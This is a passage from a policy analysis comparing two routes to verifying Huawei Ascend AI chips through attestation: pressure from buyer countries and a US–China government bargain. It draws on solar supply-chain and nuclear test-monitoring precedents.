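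An importer had to trace each shipment back from panel to cell, wafer, ingot, polysilicon and quartz, with orders, invoices and production records for every step. Reuters reported in November 2022 that American customs officers had stopped 1,053 shipments of solar equipment between June and late October and had released none. Most came from Longi, Trina and JinkoSolar, three of the largest Chinese makers.

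For American customers, the makers bought polysilicon from plants outside China, such as Wacker's in Germany, and made the panels mostly in Southeast Asia. Crawford and Murphy (2023) of Sheffield Hallam University found in *Over-Exposed* that large manufacturers had set up separate supply chains for the United States, while other markets remained exposed to inputs from Xinjiang.

Solar manufacturers do not generally publish how much of their output is traceable, but trade figures give an upper limit. In 2023 the United States imported about 55 gigawatts of panels, including many from non-Chinese companies, while factories in China made about 499 gigawatts. The traceable lines therefore equalled at most 11 percent of production in China. Crawford and Murphy put Xinjiang's share of world polysilicon output at about 35 percent by 2022, but world output had roughly doubled since 2020, so the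 region was making about 50 percent more than before.

Cost explains the split. In mid-2024, polysilicon sold for about $22 a kilogram outside China and less than $5 inside it. A panel needs a little over 2 grams per watt, so using traceable polysilicon from outside China added about 4 cents a watt when Chinese panels sold for about 10 cents. Using it in every panel would have raised prices by about 40 percent for customers who had not asked for traceability.

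The separate solar supply chains have since become less secure. In 2025 Washington imposed duties on panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where factories had served American buyers. Some of the Cambodian duties exceeded 3,000 percent. An EU ban on goods made with forced labour, due to apply from December 2027, may create a second large market for traceable panels. But China's Decree 834 limits the collection of information, and Morgan Lewis advises companies to consider pausing or adjusting supply-chain audits in China because they can conflict with it. Buyers of Ascend chips also face the risk that Beijing will later forbid checks it once tolerated, which is another reason to do the checks outside China.

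The comparison with solar is imperfect because a vendor that has developed attestation can add it to another chip for little money. Huawei would have no cost reason comparable to polysilicon to leave it out of chips sold in China, and would do so because Beijing wanted it to and Chinese customers didn't care. Still, the United States mattered far more to solar makers than any foreign government does to Huawei, and they made a separate product line for it.

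### How much of China's computing the feature would reach

Attestation limited to export chips would cover none of the computing installed in China. A few of those chips might serve Chinese companies that rent computers overseas, but those companies mostly go abroad to get Nvidia chips.

The table sets possible export orders against Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026.

| Chips with outside verification | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of computing installed in China |
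|---|---|---|
| Egypt's 2,008 | 0.13% | None |
| Egypt and a 10,000-chip Malaysian order | 0.8% | None |
| The 26,300 needed to break even in the starting case | 1.8% | None |
| A full year's output, with the feature active in China too | 100% | At most about a third |

The last row assumes Beijing and Huawei choose to extend outside verification to everyone, which nothing in the export case would make them do. The estimate counts each Ascend chip as half an Nvidia H100, so a year's output of 1.5 million chips is equivalent to 750,000 H100s. The 812,000 chips Huawei shipped in 2025 add the equivalent of about 406,000 more.

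Nvidia chips make up much of the rest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly 1.07 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. The three groups together equal about 2.2 million H100s, and the verified year would be 34 percent of that total. The true share would be lower, because the total leaves out the Nvidia chips that China bought legally and all chips from Cambricon, Alibaba and the other Chinese vendors.

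A contract signed in 2027 would also come too late to add outside-witnessed keys to chips already running in Chinese data centres, unless their owners let someone enrol the chips one by one. Huawei's customers in China have no reason to agree to that, because they have no US partner to satisfy.

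## When buyer pressure can do more than a deal between governments, and when less

Buyer pressure could put verified Chinese chips in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur while Washington and Beijing are far from any agreement on chips. Only an agreement between the two governments to put governance features on chips could cover the chips inside China. As of early December 2026, neither route is known to have produced a verified Chinese chip.

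### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments have bargained over chip exports and talked about AI safety, but no public account of those talks mentions governance features on Chinese chips.

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration mainly because generalist diplomats ran it without help from institutions that understood advanced models and had authority over them.

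In their trade talks, the US and China have both treated export controls as something they can trade. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China with a deal on rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, China suspended new controls on rare earths. Washington paused for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

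| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Both sides named AI as an area for cooperation | Trump said they had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell line |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue between governments | The US trade representative said export controls on chips did not come up |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | The US kept controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks |
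| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military actions that use AI | Commerce had announced its data-centre rule three days earlier |

China's foreign ministry announced the May agreement on AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's analysis appeared in July. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans excluded only chip controls, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

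The leaders approved the incident channel days later, but it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the official texts, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to the term, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

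After Shenzhen, Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. There is no sign that officials raised features on Chinese chips, though they could have done so in private.

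A bargain would also need Washington to offer something Beijing wants. Relaxed export controls are the obvious candidate, since CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* concludes that Beijing hopes to prevent new ones. But Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington had already cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, and that very few had arrived by July. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* explains that Chinese security officials distrust reliance on American chips. Beijing would probably want chipmaking equipment more, but Washington has little wish to sell it.

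Such bargains stall because each government suspects that the other would use an agreement to catch up or to learn its secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours engaging on non-technical subjects for this reason, since even a lead of a few months could matter. There is also no inspector whom both sides trust. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear what would give rivals confidence in the same data centre, because any company in the supply chain could have tampered with the chips. Leaders also dislike being seen to yield, and neither country's leader could easily claim a win from a chip that reports to the other side. After the May summit, Liu observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the White House advertised deals and Beijing advertised a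 doctrine.

### The two routes compared

| | Buyer pressure | State bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | A buyer, a vendor and BIS, with Beijing's tolerance | Both governments, including the agencies that would carry it out |
| What they can ask for | Proof of identity, firmware and location for the chips sold | The same for chips at home, and limits on how people use them |
| How many chips | 2,008 in Egypt, perhaps 12,000 with Malaysia | Potentially every new AI chip in both countries |
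| Who checks | The buyer, its US partner and a laboratory they choose | A verifier that both governments accept, which does not exist |
| How easily a side can withdraw | Vendor or buyer can stop cooperating at one site | Either leader can end the whole arrangement |

Buyer pressure requires more parties to agree than a deal between governments does, because Washington still has a say under General Prohibition 10 and Beijing has one under Chinese law. Its advantage is that the two governments do not have to promise each other anything. Each can deal separately with buyer countries such as Malaysia or Egypt and describe its decision in its own terms.

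A deal between governments could demand much more than a buyer could. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs, with verification because the countries don't trust each other. No buyer could ask Huawei for limits on somebody else's chips. But a buyer can settle practical details that diplomats tend to leave open, such as how quickly a chip must sign a report and who pays if it fails.

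**Coverage.** Egypt's order and a 10,000-chip Malaysian order would together equal about 0.8 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Even if both orders were certain, a deal between governments covering one full year of that output would need only a 0.8 percent chance of success to match their expected coverage. The chance of such a deal within two years is perhaps 2 percent, since neither side is known to have raised the subject. The deal would therefore cover more chips in expectation.

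That calculation overstates what a deal between governments could do, because it leaves out the chips already in use. Before governments could rely on chips that run only under agreed rules, they would have to find the factories and perhaps the older computing clusters, probably with satellite images and other non-technical methods, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The calculation also treats every chip as equally useful, although engineers would learn far more from the first working site than from the tenth.

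*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors walking through an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computation. Buyer pressure and a deal between governments therefore both depend heavily on what the chips record about themselves. A buyer in Cairo can add its own key to each chip and has little reason to help Huawei forge reports. Inside China, the government being checked would have authority over both the data centre and the chip's maker, which makes the same attestation much less convincing.

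**Withdrawal.** A buyer has the most protection before it makes its final payment. After that, Huawei could stop supplying approved firmware values, and the buyer could stop sharing reports with its partner. The partner would still have some leverage through future supplies of American chips. A failure in Cairo need not affect a site in Malaysia, but if one government withdrew from a deal between governments, the other would probably be freed from its commitments too. Such deals can also be short. In September, the leaders extended the trade truce by only two months, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

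### What buyers avoid and what they cannot avoid

A Chinese official who lets Huawei meet a customer's security requirement makes no public concession to the United States. The buyer can also keep the terms confidential, as Microsoft and G42 did with their assurance agreement. But other buyers cannot copy terms they have not seen, and outsiders cannot judge whether the checks are any good.

Buyers can also take small steps more easily than governments negotiating a deal. If attestation fails on 2,008 chips, the buyer loses time and perhaps some money, but neither government's security depends on the result. A procurement ministry has clear authority over its own order and can hire a laboratory for the technical work. By contrast, Asia Society finds that in both Washington and Beijing the people who can evaluate advanced AI often lack authority, and the people with authority often lack the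 expertise. And if Huawei does its own engineering, American officials have less reason to fear that cooperation will teach China something valuable.

Buyers have no such advantage with chips inside China, where Huawei doesn't need to please them. Buyers also need Washington's approval, which is hard to rely on. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent chip policy inconsistent, with the administration relaxing some controls while Congress pushes to tighten them. A buyer that won permission for an Ascend site in 2027 would need that permission to last for the life of the chips, probably beyond the presidential inauguration in January 2029.

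Buyer pressure is also a poor fallback if talks between Washington and Beijing collapse. A crisis would make Washington less willing to excuse an Ascend purchase and Beijing less willing to let Huawei answer foreign questions. Buyers have their best chance when relations are calm enough that neither government wants to punish third countries, but the two still cannot agree on chips directly. Late 2026 is arguably such a period, though November's chip rule shows how quickly it could end.

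### A standard that vendors and buyers can cite

If there were an international standard for AI chip attestation, Malaysia could require conformity in a single line of a tender. The standard would define the report format, the challenge that proves a report is fresh, and how a buyer adds its own key. Huawei could then say it was meeting an international norm, and Nvidia could cite the same document. The Trusted Platform Module is a precedent, since its 2015 international standard allows Chinese algorithms alongside Western ones.

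A buyer's national standards body, such as Malaysia's, would have to start by proposing the work and finding other countries willing to supply experts. Huawei's place on the Entity List need not prevent this, because since 2020 BIS has allowed American companies to share certain technology with listed firms in standards bodies.

The larger risk is a weak standard. Vendors could agree on a report format fairly easily, but they have a commercial reason to control the keys and reference values. If buyer-held keys became optional, Huawei could claim conformity and still be the only party vouching for its chips. International standards also commonly take about three years to develop, so one started in early 2027 would come out after Huawei's planned 970 chip.

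### One clause for a group of buyers

Several governments could adopt the same procurement clause without waiting for a standard. It might read: "The purchaser must be able to verify the identity and firmware of every accelerator without the supplier's participation." Because the clause names neither Huawei nor Washington, each government could defend it as protection against any supplier, including Nvidia. It would also support pooled orders.

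CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggested a related idea in 2025, that middle-tier countries might together build AI systems that gave them some independence from Washington. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now have a more specific common interest because November's rule put all four under the same licence requirement. Malaysia would be the natural country to go first, since it has been evaluating Ascend chips and has not announced a supplier.

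The main obstacle to joint pressure from buyers would be governments making separate deals. The UAE won its list of approved buyers by negotiating alone, and any Southeast Asian government that could do the same would have little reason to wait for its neighbours. Beijing could also organise buyers itself. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. It could use these partnerships to promote a version of attestation in which the buyer or a Chinese body runs the verifier, without an American partner.

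### American permission for third countries

Washington could make buyer pressure much stronger by telling Malaysia that an Ascend site that meets published checks would not count against Malaysia's licences for Nvidia chips. Malaysia could then present those checks to Huawei as its own purchasing terms. BIS would first have to offer the conditional authorisation that General Prohibition 10 makes necessary.

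The new offer would reverse an earlier US approach by rewarding proof about Chinese equipment instead of separation from Chinese suppliers. Under the January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, while a single approved company could install up to about 320,000. Applicants had to show that they were trying to cut supply ties with China, according to the CSIS analysis.

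American politics would be the first thing to stop the offer. The Commerce Department is under public scrutiny over its control of chip sales abroad, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), and permission for Huawei chips would be hard to defend. Beijing could also stop the offer if it made Huawei's cooperation a condition under American law. BIS would do better to judge whatever evidence the buyer chooses to submit and leave the buyer to negotiate with Huawei.

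### From an export site to a state bargain

A working export site could give American and Chinese officials test results to negotiate from, instead of each other's assurances. Suppose Malaysia ran one hall of Nvidia chips and one of Ascend chips, and a laboratory checked both with the same verifier for two years. The laboratory could publish how often untampered chips failed the check, whether attackers copied keys and how long vendors took to fix flaws.

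The nuclear precedent is encouraging. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that trust-building work on verification tools underpinned nuclear agreements. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, took effect in 1990. Scientists outside the American government had shown that monitoring on Soviet soil was possible before the two governments ran their joint experiment.

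Western and Chinese researchers have already laid some shared groundwork for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The two countries might accept a buyer's data centre as a test site more readily than one in the US or China.

The buyer must move first by putting a right to publish test results in its contract. Huawei may refuse, since every published flaw would help its competitors as well as attackers. Even if it agreed, chips that passed in Kuala Lumpur would not have been tested against an operator working with Huawei and the Chinese state to deceive the verifier. The results would show that two rival vendors' chips can pass the same outside check. No one has shown that yet, but a deal between governments would need stronger evidence.

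### The risk of making Chinese chips respectable

The strongest objection to buyer pressure is that it could make Chinese chips more acceptable abroad while adding very little oversight. An attested Ascend site would reassure other governments, including many that never intend to share an attestation report with anyone. In Egypt, attestation could show that the chips were running approved firmware while police used them to match faces against the population database. Beijing could also cite the exported chips as evidence of good conduct and refuse any checks at home.

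How much Washington would gain by accepting verification depends on how many sales would happen anyway. Suppose it accepted and ten sites using Huawei's Ascend chips opened. If eight would have opened anyway, Washington would gain reports from those eight, but its acceptance would have added two sites. If only one would have opened anyway, it would gain reports from that one, but its acceptance would have added nine.

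Today's evidence favours the objection. No large government order for Ascend chips is known to have gone through, and American counter-offers seem to be working. A general authorisation now would probably create more sales than it would bring under supervision.

The case is better for chips already delivered, since refusing to verify them would not reverse the delivery. Washington could limit an authorisation to sites that were operating before it announced the policy, so that nobody could buy first and ask for approval later. This limit would remove most of the encouragement to new buyers, but also most of the buyers' leverage over Huawei. Huawei would have to add attestation for customers who had already paid and had little left to withhold.
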